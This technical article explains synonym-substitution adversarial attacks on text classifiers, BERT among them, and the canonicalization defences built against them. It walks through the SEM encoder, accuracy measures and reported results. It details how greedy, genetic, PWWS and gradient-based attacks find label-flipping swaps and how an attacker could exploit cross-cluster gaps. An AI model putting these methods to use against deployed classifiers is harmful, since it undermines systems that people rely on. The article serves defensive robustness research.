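# Synonym canonicalization: text classifiers that give one answer for every word in a synonym cluster

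## Synonym-swap attacks and the idea of a shared representative

Synonym canonicalization defends text classifiers against attacks that replace words with their synonyms. Before the classifier receives the text, a fixed function called the encoder replaces every word with a single representative of its synonym cluster. For example, "film" and "movie" might both become "movie", so swapping one for the other does not change the classifier's input.

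A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or business news or sport. It computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The classifiers in this literature learn to compute these scores from labelled examples. Most are neural networks, either convolutional (CNNs), which scan short runs of neighbouring words, or recurrent (usually LSTMs), which process the words in order. A standard test dataset is IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing.

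A classifier can do well on ordinary reviews and still fail on near copies of them. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe a review that complains of terrible acting and a terrible plot, which their LSTM labelled negative with 78% confidence. When they changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the LSTM labelled the review positive. Twenty volunteers who labelled 100 such altered reviews gave the original label in 92.3% of their answers. Misspellings can also fool classifiers. A spell checker easily detects them, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, but it doesn't flag synonyms such as "horrific", because they are spelled correctly.

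### Word vectors and counter-fitting

To automate such swaps, an attacker needs a machine-readable list of words that can replace each other, usually derived from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word as a point in space. Training programs compute these vectors from large amounts of text and place two words close together when they occur in similar contexts.

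Words with opposite meanings, such as "east" and "west" or "expensive" and "inexpensive", often appear in nearly the same sentences, so ordinary word vectors place them close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The procedure starts from finished vectors and moves them to reduce the sum of three penalties. The distance *d* between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

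- For each antonym pair the penalty is max(0, 1 − *d*), which disappears once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
- For each synonym pair the penalty is *d* itself, which pulls the two together.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, the penalty is any increase in their distance. This term preserves what the original vectors had captured from text.

The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Before the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive"; afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. For GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between vector distances and these human rankings from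 0.41 to 0.58.

Counter-fitted vectors became the common source of synonyms for both attackers and defenders, but they are much less reliable for this than a thesaurus. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov et al., 2018) lists "inclement", "naughty" and "rotten" among the neighbours of "bad". Each fits some uses of "bad" but is absurd in others.

### Substitution sets

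A word's substitution set contains the word itself and the words an attacker may replace it with. Alzantot and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and discarded any beyond a distance of 0.5. They also used a language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to drop candidates that did not fit the surrounding words. Their attack looked up neighbours again after every change, so one swap could affect which other swaps were allowed, and a word could be replaced several times and end up far from the original.

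Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, removed that complication by fixing each position's substitution set from the original text and allowing at most one replacement per position. The attacker can then choose at each position independently, so the number of possible texts is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. A review with 100 replaceable words and one alternative for each has 2^100 variants, about 10^30. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 variants for IMDB reviews and a maximum of 10^271, too many to check one by one.

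Harmful variants are also hard to find by chance. When Kuleshov and colleagues swapped words at random in Yelp restaurant reviews, their LSTM's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.5%. When they chose swaps to cause errors, it fell to 24.0%. So a classifier can look stable under casual testing even when most texts have a variant that it misclassifies.

### Four measures of accuracy

Researchers cannot enumerate the variants, so they report several different accuracies, which are easy to confuse. Suppose we test a classifier on 100 reviews.

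It labels 90 of them correctly as written. Its *standard accuracy* is 90%.

Now suppose that someone with unlimited time tried every allowed combination of swaps on every review, and that 60 of the 100 reviews kept the correct label under all of them. The *robust accuracy* is then 60%. This is the relevant measure against a determined attacker, but in general no one can compute it directly.

People can run an attack to estimate robust accuracy. Suppose the attack finds a harmful combination for 22 of the 90 reviews and finds none for the other 68. The *accuracy under attack* is then 68%. But eight of those 68 reviews do have harmful variants, which the search missed. A failed search is weak evidence that no harmful variant exists, so accuracy under attack may overstate robust accuracy but cannot understate it.

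A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Some methods can prove that no allowed combination changes the label of a given review, without listing the variants. They do this by reasoning about a larger and simpler set of possibilities than the real one, so they sometimes fail on reviews that are in fact safe. If the proof succeeds for 51 reviews, the *certified accuracy* is 51%, which is lower than the robust accuracy because the proof failed on nine safe reviews.

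Accuracy under attack overstates a model's robustness by an amount that depends on the search used. Alzantot and colleagues ran two searches against the same IMDB model, starting from reviews it had classified correctly and changing at most 20% of the words. A greedy search succeeded on 52% of the reviews and a genetic algorithm on 97%. An evaluator who ran only the greedy search would have reported 48% accuracy under attack on these reviews, but the genetic algorithm reduces it to 3%.

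The two limits can be far apart. Jia and colleagues trained one CNN on IMDB reviews and copies of them with random word swaps. It scored 35.2% under the genetic attack, but its certified accuracy was 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two. They computed the certificate with interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper bounds on each number through the network. A second CNN, trained specifically to make these bounds tight, scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, so its robust accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews is known to within a percentage point.

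### Three attacks

Most results on synonym defences come from three search procedures. *Greedy search*, from Kuleshov and colleagues, tries every permitted one-word change at each step and keeps the one that most favours a wrong label. The *genetic algorithm* of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, mixes pairs of the more damaging ones word by word, and adds another swap to each offspring until one changes the label. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced *probability-weighted word saliency* (PWWS), which finds the most damaging synonym for each word. PWWS then makes the swaps in order of that damage, weighted by how much the classifier's confidence depends on the original word.

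All three can work from the classifier's output scores alone, and they change few words. PWWS cut the accuracy of a CNN on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words, about a dozen in a review of average length. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new framework that uses the genetic approach, called GAversary.

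The attacks vary in which synonyms they use. For PWWS, Ren and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and also allowed a name to be replaced with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. Accuracy under PWWS therefore means little unless the reader knows which substitution sets the experimenters used.

Alzantot and colleagues tried to make a classifier more robust by training it on successful attacks. They generated 1,000 altered reviews, added them to the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified those altered reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. A thousand examples cover very little of a space with 10^31 variants per review. Canonicalization instead removes synonym variation before the classifier receives the text.

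### An old idea in computing

Canonicalization means converting data that can take several equivalent forms into one standard form. It long predates attacks on neural networks, and security engineers use it for much the same reason as defenders against synonym-swap attacks.

File names are the simplest case. CERT's *FIO16-J. Canonicalize path names before validating them*, a rule for writing secure Java programs, describes a program that should open only files in the folder /img/. A user who supplies "../etc/passwd" produces the path /img/../etc/passwd. This path starts with the permitted folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to /etc/passwd. The remedy is to resolve every path to its canonical form before checking it. CERT lists a program that does this conversion after the check as faulty, because the misleading path has already passed.

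Search engines do something similar with words. A lemmatizer reduces "am", "are" and "is" to the dictionary form "be", and a stemmer cuts endings off by rule, so that a query for one form finds documents with another. According to Stanford NLP's *Stemming and lemmatization*, a section of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, the exact form doesn't matter, only which words share it. Merging too many words makes searches less precise. The Porter stemmer, a standard tool for English since 1980, reduces "operate", "operating", "operative" and "operational" to "oper", so a search for "operative" and "dentistry" also returns documents that contain another form of "operate" instead of "operative". For true synonyms such as "car" and "automobile", Stanford NLP describes an engine that keeps the words separate and looks up both, which takes more storage and computation than merging them.

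The closest precedent comes from network security. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic entering a site for signs of attack. An attacker can send two conflicting versions of the same piece of data, one harmless and one not, knowing that different computers resolve the conflict differently. The detector may then reconstruct the harmless message while the target reconstructs the other. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normalizer that sits in front of both machines and rewrites the stream so that only one reading remains. When data conflict, for example, it could overwrite later versions with the first. Normalization can destroy information that somebody needs here too. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many network hops it may travel. Raising all low counters to a large value removes one ambiguity, but Handley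 and colleagues point out that it also breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low values.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, later described the general method for machine learning, which they called normalize-and-predict. It converts every input to a normal form, and the model trains and predicts only on normal forms. They applied it to malware detection and to identifying who wrote a piece of source code, where an attacker can rewrite a program without changing what it does.

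### From normalizers to synonym clusters

The idea first appeared for text classifiers in 2019, when Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words alike and decided against it. If every word must share a class with its neighbours, and those neighbours with theirs, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary end up in a single class. That class includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could not work with it.

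The objection applies to one way of forming the groups, and other researchers soon tried different ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, placed an encoder in front of an otherwise unmodified classifier and formed limited clusters from counter-fitted vectors. In 2020 Jones and colleagues proposed Robust Encodings, which defends against typing errors by mapping sentences to a smaller set of codes. Base-Inflection Encoding, also from 2020, reduces inflected words to their base forms, much as a lemmatizer does.

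In all versions of the synonym defence discussed here, each word belongs to exactly one cluster, and a word without usable synonyms forms its own cluster. An in-cluster swap replaces a word with another member of its cluster. A cross-cluster swap replaces a word with one that the attacker's substitution set allows but that belongs to a different cluster.

Suppose "film" and "movie" share the representative "movie", "terrible" and "horrific" share the representative "terrible", and "acting" is alone in its cluster. An attacker changes "this film had terrible acting" to "this film had horrific acting". The encoder turns both sentences into "this movie had terrible acting".

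## Why a shared representative fixes the prediction

Write a text as a sequence of words, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The encoder E looks up each word separately in a fixed table, so E(x) = (E(x₁), …, E(xₙ)). A classifier g then assigns a label to the encoded text. The complete system is

f(x) = g(E(x)).

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) use the same two-part form to defend against typing errors. They build the encoder first, encode the training texts, and then train g on the encoded texts by the standard method.

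### The proof

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, and every changed word stays in its cluster. At each position the old word and the new one have the same representative, so E(x′ᵢ) = E(xᵢ). The two encoded texts therefore agree word for word, E(x′) = E(x), and g receives the same input both times:

f(x′) = g(E(x′)) = g(E(x)) = f(x).

The prediction stays the same no matter how many words an attacker swaps for synonyms in the same cluster. Replacing the same word repeatedly, as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues could, has no effect either, because each in-cluster swap leaves the word in its original cluster.

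The proof requires only that g always give the same label to the same input. The classifier can be a neural network of any size, or another company's service whose weights the defender cannot inspect. The defender doesn't have to compute bounds on its output or train it in a special way. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, point out that training on adversarial examples usually relies on gradients, which decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers lack. An encoder works with those classifiers too. But a classifier that involves chance, such as a language model that samples its answer, can label the same text differently on two runs, so the encoder fixes only the probability of each label.

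The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system, because even that attacker can't make g return two labels for one input. In their work on normalize-and-predict, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model's structure, its parameters and the defence. But a copy of the cluster table still helps an attacker, because it shows which allowed swaps cross from one cluster to another.

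Conversely, if every representative is a member of its own cluster, any classifier h that gives the same label to texts differing only by in-cluster swaps can be written as g(E(x)), however h was trained. Since x and E(x) differ only by such swaps, h(x) = h(E(x)), so h itself can serve as g. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, prove the general version for data with mathematical symmetries, such as graphs whose nodes can be renumbered. For synonyms, this means that no other method invariant to the same swaps can reach an accuracy that is impossible with an encoder, although training may not find the best g.

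### Which attacks the guarantee covers

The proof covers swaps within a cluster, but an attacker chooses words from substitution sets. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified robustness, still builds these sets from nearest neighbours. The guarantee covers such an attack on every text exactly when each word's substitution set lies inside that word's cluster.

If the condition holds, every allowed swap is an in-cluster swap and the proof applies. If it fails, some word w has an allowed replacement v with a different representative. Replacing w with v then changes the text's encoding, and some classifier will label the two encodings differently. A particular classifier g may still give both the same label, but the encoder no longer guarantees it.

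For a single text, only the words in that text have to meet the condition. If some of them fail it, the defender can list the encodings that the attacker can reach and run g on each. The number of reachable encodings is the product, over all positions, of the number of clusters that contain words from that position's substitution set. This is often far smaller than the number of altered texts. Jones and colleagues computed robust accuracy for their typo defence this way. They counted the 0.009% of test texts with more than 10,000 reachable encodings as successful attacks.

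### Chains of allowed swaps

The coverage condition requires two words to share a cluster whenever the attacker may replace one with the other. Each word belongs to only one cluster, so if A must share a cluster with B, and B with C, then all three must be in the same cluster, even if the attacker may not replace A with C.

A connected component of the graph consists of a word and every word reachable from it through such chains. A cluster that contains one word of a component must contain the whole component, so every cluster is either a single component or a union of several. The components are the smallest clusters that meet this requirement, and merging them adds no protection.

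The rest of this discussion uses a small example with invented distances. Four words lie on a line, with "great" at 0, "good" at 0.4, "fair" at 0.8 and "mediocre" at 1.2. The attacker may swap two words if they are less than 0.5 apart, the threshold Wang and colleagues use for synonym encoding. The allowed swaps are therefore great–good, good–fair and fair–mediocre, each in both directions.

| Clusters | Allowed swaps that cross clusters |
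|---|---|
| Each word alone | great–good, good–fair, fair–mediocre |
| {great}, {good, fair}, {mediocre} | great–good, fair–mediocre |
| {great, good}, {fair, mediocre} | good–fair |
| {great, good, fair}, {mediocre} | fair–mediocre |
| {great, good, fair, mediocre} | none |

Only the single cluster covers all three swaps. It also makes "a great film" and "a mediocre film" identical to the classifier, even though "great" and "mediocre" are 1.2 apart and the attacker is not allowed to swap them.

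Two clusters of two words give partial protection. Here "good" represents "good" and "great", and "fair" represents "fair" and "mediocre". The attacker can write "a great cast in a mediocre story" in four ways by swapping words within each cluster, and all four become "a good cast in a fair story". But the attacker can also change "a good cast" to "a fair cast", which has a different encoding because the two words are in different clusters. The defender has to run the classifier on both phrases to find out whether the label stays the same.

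One-way swaps count as well. They arise when each word's list of neighbours has a maximum length, because "good" may then be on the list for "fair" while "fair" isn't on the list for "good". In their 2020 paper on program authorship, Wang and colleagues ignore the direction of the lines when they form components. Suppose the attacker can change "fair" into "good" or "mediocre" but can't reverse either change. A text with "fair" must have the same encoding as both of its variants, so "good" and "mediocre" share a cluster even though no sequence of swaps leads from one to the other.

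Real synonym lists contain such chains, and meaning drifts along them. *Fighting with the Sparsity of Synonymy Dictionaries* (2017) describes an attempt to enlarge Russian synonym dictionaries by pairing words already linked by a chain of synonyms. Some of the new pairs were sound, such as "show up" and "appear", but others were not, such as "boss" and "tsar" or "cue" and "whip". According to the paper, no word is a perfect synonym of another, so each extra step may lose the relation.

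*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also uses chains of synonyms, but for a defence that averages the classifier's answers over random substitutions. It limits the drift by keeping, by default, only the 100 closest words from each word's chain-connected group. An encoder cannot trim a component this way without leaving some allowed swap uncovered. The clustering algorithm has to find the places where cutting components does the least harm.

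### Invariance is not correctness

The proof shows that synonym swaps don't change the label, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. For example, no swap can change the answer of a classifier that labels every review positive, yet its standard and robust accuracy are both 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. An encoder that maps every text to the same encoding makes any classifier behind it give every text the same label.

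Wrong labels are as stable as right ones. If f labels a negative review positive, it also labels every covered variant positive, and an attacker who wants that label can submit the review as written. If a spam filter wrongly blocks an honest user's email, the user can't get it through by choosing different words from the same clusters.

When the clusters cover every allowed swap, any text that the system labels correctly as written stays correct under all of those swaps, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy and an ordinary test measures both. Jones and colleagues report such a case, in which the attacker could reorder the letters inside a word but had to keep the first and last letters in place. This reordering never changes the first letter, the last letter or the collection of letters between them, so clusters based on these three features cover every allowed change.

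They tested this encoder on six language tasks with BERT, a model that Google pretrained on a large amount of text and developers train further, or fine-tune, for their own tasks. Without the encoder, BERT averaged 86.2% on unaltered text and 15.7% under attack. With it, standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and robust accuracy were all 81.4%. The attack caused no errors beyond those the system already made on unaltered text.

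### What an implementation must get right

In the proof, E is a function on words, but software receives strings of characters, so whether the encoded texts are identical depends on several practical details.

The encoder must be deterministic, and its choice of representative may depend only on the cluster. *Discrete Moving Frames, Semi-Algebraic Invariants and the Graph Canonization Problem* (2026) makes the general point that any such rule works, provided that a fixed rule also breaks ties. For words, the rule could be to take the most frequent member, breaking ties alphabetically. The proof fails if the rule also depends on the surrounding sentence, because swapping a synonym at one position could then change the representative at another.

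Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, search for the rotation, scaling or shear that makes an image look most like the classifier's training data. This doesn't guarantee a unique standard form, because several transformations may score equally well, and two rotated copies of one image can then end up in different forms. Lindner and colleagues accept this because the method often works well in practice. A word encoder needs no search because it looks up each word's representative in a table. The image method also leaves typical-looking images unchanged, which preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs. A synonym defence would fail if it did this, because two ordinary-looking variants of a sentence would both skip the encoder and reach the classifier as different texts.

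Encoding must come before subword tokenization, the step in which models such as BERT split less common words into pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits "unfolds" into "un", "fold" and "s", so an encoder that ran after this step would look up "fold" instead of the word the writer used. Two synonyms may also split into different numbers of pieces, in which case swapping them would shift the position of everything that follows. The classifier also must not receive any information that bypasses the encoder. If g also used the length of the original text in characters, replacing "film" with "movie" could change the prediction.

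The lookup has to recognise every form a word can take. *Caliper* (2026), a study that replaces variable names in reasoning problems with neutral placeholders, gives a workable method. The method ignores case, so "Smoking" and "SMOKING" match the same entry, and it matches whole words only. It tries longer phrases first, so that "tar deposit" matches as a unit before either of its parts. It also lists plurals, including irregular ones such as "children".

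Attackers use inflected forms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists "date", "dates" and "dated" among the candidates that counter-fitted vectors supply for the word "on". Each form needs its own entry in the table, and its substitution set must also meet the coverage condition.

The encoder also needs a rule for words missing from the table. If it leaves them unchanged, swapping "film" for an unlisted synonym such as "flick" changes the encoded text. Mapping all unknown words to one common token makes them interchangeable with each other, but "film" and "flick" still have different encodings. The problem is fully solved only if the table contains every word in the attacker's substitution sets.

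Finally, developers should use the same encoder for training and prediction to protect accuracy. The proof of invariance holds even if g was trained on unencoded text, or if somebody later replaces "movie" with "film" as a representative, because the encoder still maps covered variants to one text. But g would then receive text unlike its training data and would make more mistakes, each repeated across all covered variants of the same input.

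### Choosing the representative

The proof allows any token to represent a cluster, provided that no other cluster uses it. A classifier trained from scratch has to learn every token, so it can learn "cluster 17" as easily as "movie". A pretrained model has already learned a lot about "movie" but nothing about "cluster 17", so Jones and colleagues use each cluster's most frequent word when they fine-tune BERT. They note that this is unnecessary when training from scratch. For unknown words, they use the placeholder that stood for hidden words during BERT's pretraining.

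Two sets of experiments show how much accuracy a pretrained model loses when words no longer have their usual meanings. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) replaced each word in a dataset with a random other word, using the same replacements in the training and test texts. This merges no words, so any loss comes from the mismatch with what BERT had learned. On SNLI, where the model must judge how two sentences relate logically, accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. On QNLI, where it must decide whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. On all four classification tasks, BERT on scrambled text still did better than an LSTM on normal English.

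*Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) tested a case closer to invented tokens by replacing all of a pretrained model's word vectors with random ones, which left it with no prior information about any word. Performance dropped drastically, and further training on 15 million tokens of text did not restore it. The same models largely recovered from changes in word order.

Both experiments altered the whole vocabulary. An encoder with invented tokens could leave words without synonyms unchanged, so the loss would probably be smaller, but the results still favour real words for pretrained models. However, a real word keeps its old associations. If "good" represents all four words in the running example, a pretrained model initially treats "a mediocre film" as praise, and fine-tuning has to teach it that "good" is now a much weaker signal.

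## Greedy synonym clusters in a word-vector space

Wang and colleagues first posted the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), an encoder that builds its clusters greedily, in September 2019 and last revised it in June 2021. The algorithm goes through the vocabulary once, gives each word a representative based on the assignments made so far, and never changes an assignment. This is simple and takes little computation, but the clusters depend on the order of the words and may not cover every swap an attacker can make.

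### The algorithm

SEM starts from a vocabulary and a set of counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Each word w has a neighbour list, written Syn(w, δ, k), which contains the k nearest other words whose straight-line distance from w is less than δ. Wang and colleagues set k = 10 and δ = 0.5, after trying distances from 0 to 1.2. At the start, no word has a representative. The algorithm sorts the vocabulary by frequency, with the most common words first, and then handles each word w as follows:

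1. If w already has a representative, skip it.
2. Otherwise, check whether any word on w's neighbour list has a representative. If so, w takes the representative of the nearest such word.
3. If no word on the list has one, w becomes its own representative.
4. After step 2 or 3, give w's representative to every word on its list that still lacks one.

When the pass ends, every word has exactly one representative, and every representative belongs to its own cluster. The developer then trains the classifier on encoded text. Wang and colleagues do not change the network's architecture or add training data.

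The stated aim of SEM is to map every synonym variant of a text to the same text. By the coverage condition, this requires each chain-connected component of words to have a single representative. SEM never merges two components, because a representative only passes from a word to its neighbours. But it can split one component into several clusters, and every such split leaves at least one allowed swap uncovered.

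### The four-word chain in two orders

In the running example, "great", "good", "fair" and "mediocre" lie on a line, each 0.4 from the next, so each word's only neighbours are the words directly beside it.

Suppose the algorithm visits the words in the order great, mediocre, good, fair. "Great" becomes the representative of itself and its only neighbour, "good", which doesn't have one yet. "Mediocre" likewise becomes the representative of itself and its only neighbour, "fair". The algorithm then skips "good" and "fair" because they already have representatives. The clusters are {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, so the allowed swap between "good" and "fair" replaces a word with one from a different cluster.

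Now suppose it visits "good" first. "Good" becomes the representative of itself and its two neighbours, "great" and "fair". "Mediocre" gets the same representative through its neighbour "fair". Whatever the order of the last three visits, all four words become "good", and this single cluster covers every allowed swap.

Of the 24 possible orders, 18 produce a single cluster and six split the words into two pairs. The split occurs when the algorithm starts at one end of the chain and reaches the other end before that end's neighbor. If "great" is the most frequent of the four, for instance, the result depends on whether "fair" or "mediocre" is more common. Two developers who count frequencies in different collections of text could therefore get different clusters from the same vectors.

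### Which swaps the greedy pass covers

SEM guarantees full coverage for words that represent themselves. A word becomes its own representative only if no word on its neighbour list has one yet, and step 4 then gives its representative to the whole list. Later steps never change an assignment, so an attacker who draws replacements from the same list cannot change the encoding by replacing a representative. Uncovered swaps can only start from words that got their representative from another word. SEM therefore could never produce the clusters {great}, {good, fair} and {mediocre}, because if "great" represented itself, "good" would have to join it.

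One argument for visiting frequent words first is that words visited early are more likely to become representatives, so a larger share of the words in an ordinary text should be fully covered.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of processing order with words in three regions of the vector space. If the algorithm processes the left region, then the right, then the middle, the words get two representatives. If it goes from left to right or right to left, they all share one. Wang and colleagues also tested the order on IMDB by sorting varying numbers of words by frequency and attacking four classifiers under each setting. They conclude that the order can change a word's representative and even separate words from the same synonym set. An earlier version of their paper, *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019), lists the algorithm without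 the sorting step, which the 2021 version applies to the whole vocabulary.

The splits probably also make SEM usable. Jia and colleagues' neighbour graph had one huge component that included both "good" and "bad". Wang and colleagues use the same kind of vectors and the same distance limit, so their graph probably has a similar component. If SEM had given every word in that component the same representative, a sentiment classifier could hardly have reached the 87% standard accuracy they report on IMDB. The greedy pass must have split any such component, and an attacker can look for word swaps across the splits.

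### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues tested SEM on IMDB, AG's News (news articles labeled by topic, with four topics) and Yahoo! Answers (questions and answers labeled by topic, with ten topics). On each dataset they trained a CNN, an LSTM, a Bi-LSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and BERT. They attacked each classifier with greedy search, PWWS and the genetic algorithm, using 200 randomly sampled texts per dataset because the attacks are slow.

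The table gives standard accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any one of the three attacks, in percent.

| Dataset | Classifier | Standard, no defence | Under attack, no defence | Standard, SEM | Under attack, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 88.7 | 4.4 | 86.8 | 66.4 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 87.3 | 2.2 | 86.8 | 72.2 |
| IMDB | Bi-LSTM | 88.2 | 1.8 | 87.6 | 71.6 |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.3 | 24.5 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
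| AG's News | CNN | 92.3 | 36.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |
| AG's News | LSTM | 92.6 | 29.0 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| AG's News | Bi-LSTM | 92.5 | 29.0 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| AG's News | BERT | 94.6 | 58.5 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 68.4 | 10.3 | 65.8 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 71.6 | 15.8 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bi-LSTM | 72.3 | 13.0 | 70.2 | 53.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 77.7 | 15.7 | 76.2 | 66.4 |

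The encoder made a large difference in all twelve cases and lowered standard accuracy by less than three points. Adversarial training helped much less. Wang and colleagues retrained each classifier with extra PWWS examples, equal in number to 10% of the training set. The IMDB LSTM then scored 3.6% under PWWS, compared with 2.2% without a defence and 77.3% with SEM.

Several of these percentages match the classifier's standard accuracy multiplied by the share of sampled texts that it still labelled correctly after the attack. In the 2019 version, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. For the IMDB CNN with SEM, 86.8% × 153/200 is 66.4%, which would mean that greedy search succeeded on 47 of the 200 reviews. The 66.4% can't be a plain share of 200 texts, because it isn't a multiple of 0.5%. The 89.3% for BERT, which is the same under all three attacks,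 doesn't fit this calculation.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Swapping words within a cluster cannot change SEM's prediction, so every successful attack must include at least one swap that changes the encoding by replacing a word with one from another cluster. If greedy search did succeed on 47 reviews, all 47 altered reviews contain such a swap. The drop from 86.8% to 66.4% is therefore direct evidence that SEM's clusters don't cover the attacker's substitution sets.

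SEM's published figures are therefore accuracies under attack, which are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report how many test texts meet the coverage condition. For the other texts, the defender could run the classifier on every reachable encoding, as Jones and colleagues did for typing errors. This is feasible for a short news item with three or four exposed words, but a long review with 20 exposed words, each with two reachable representatives, has about a million encodings.

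The encoder may also make attacks less effective at finding the harmful swaps that remain. On Yahoo! Answers, the genetic algorithm reduced the undefended LSTM's accuracy to 15.8%, and greedy search reduced it to 27.6%. With SEM, the order reversed: the LSTM scored 66.2% under the genetic algorithm and 48.6% under greedy search. Testing with only the genetic algorithm would have overstated the defended model's accuracy under attack by almost 18 points.

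Wang and colleagues suggest a reason in the 2019 version. With SEM in place, the genetic algorithm gains nothing from its first attempt to replace most words, so it may leave them unchanged. It accepts a swap only if the swap immediately lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and swaps within a cluster leave that confidence exactly the same. On the IMDB CNN, it replaced 9.3% of the words without SEM and 4.3% with it. An attacker with a copy of the cluster table could try only swaps between clusters, which are far fewer. None of the three attacks does this, so a search designed for SEM might lower the figures further.

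Wang and colleagues also devised an attack, the improved genetic algorithm (IGA), that can exploit chains of synonyms. It can replace the same word several times, up to a fixed limit, and looks up the current word's neighbours each time. With the clusters {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, an attacker who may replace "great" only once can reach "good", which has the same representative. IGA can replace "great" with "good" and then "good" with "fair", which changes the encoding. To defend against IGA, the clusters must therefore cover every word reachable in the permitted number of steps, not just the original word's substitution set.

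### Attacks prepared on other models

An attacker who can't query the defended classifier might prepare altered texts on another model and hope that they fool the defended one too. Wang and colleagues tested this on AG's News. Texts that PWWS altered to fool an undefended CNN reduced that CNN's accuracy to 37.5%. A CNN with SEM classified 87.0% of the same texts correctly, and an LSTM with SEM 90.5%.

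SEM does better on transferred texts than under direct attack because the attacker chose the swaps without regard to the clusters. Many of the swaps were presumably between words in the same cluster, and the encoder removes those completely. PWWS reduced accuracy to 80.5% when it attacked the defended CNN directly, so the test on transferred texts overstates SEM's robustness.

The encoder provides only part of the protection, because the altered texts often failed against other undefended models too. Undefended BERT correctly classified 90.5% of the PWWS texts prepared on the CNN, the same share as BERT with SEM. On most of the other texts that Wang and colleagues prepared on a CNN, an LSTM or a Bi-LSTM, undefended BERT did slightly better than BERT with SEM. They note that the transferred attacks barely affect BERT, so its scores mostly reflect how well it classifies ordinary text.

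### Later tests

Members of the same research group tested SEM again while evaluating newer defences. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack, FGPM, that uses the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change in each word vector would affect the classifier's error. FGPM estimates a swap's effect on the error by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two word vectors. One gradient calculation covers every possible swap in a text, whereas greedy search has to query the classifier for each one. This makes FGPM about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack.

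On AG's News, FGPM reduced the accuracy of the CNN with SEM to 78.5%, while greedy search and IGA each reduced it to 80.0%, a difference of three of the 200 texts. FGPM reduced the Bi-LSTM's accuracy to 84.5%, three percentage points lower than the strongest of the other attacks did. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, no attack reduced the accuracy of any of the three networks with SEM below 94.0%.

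These experiments also clarify the original AG's News results, because Wang, Yang and their co-authors report standard accuracy on both the full test set and the 200 attacked texts. The accuracies under greedy search and PWWS are identical to those in the SEM paper. For the CNN with SEM, standard accuracy was 89.7% on the full set and 87.5% on the sample. Greedy search therefore lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on the texts it attacked, rather than the 9.7 points a reader would calculate from the SEM paper's table.

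On Yahoo! Answers, the LSTM with SEM scored 63.0% under greedy search in the 2020 experiments but 48.6% in the SEM paper. Its standard accuracy on the full test set was also higher in the 2020 experiments, at 72.8% compared with 69.0%, so the classifiers were probably trained differently. Results for the same dataset and attack can evidently vary by more than ten points for reasons that have little to do with the clusters.

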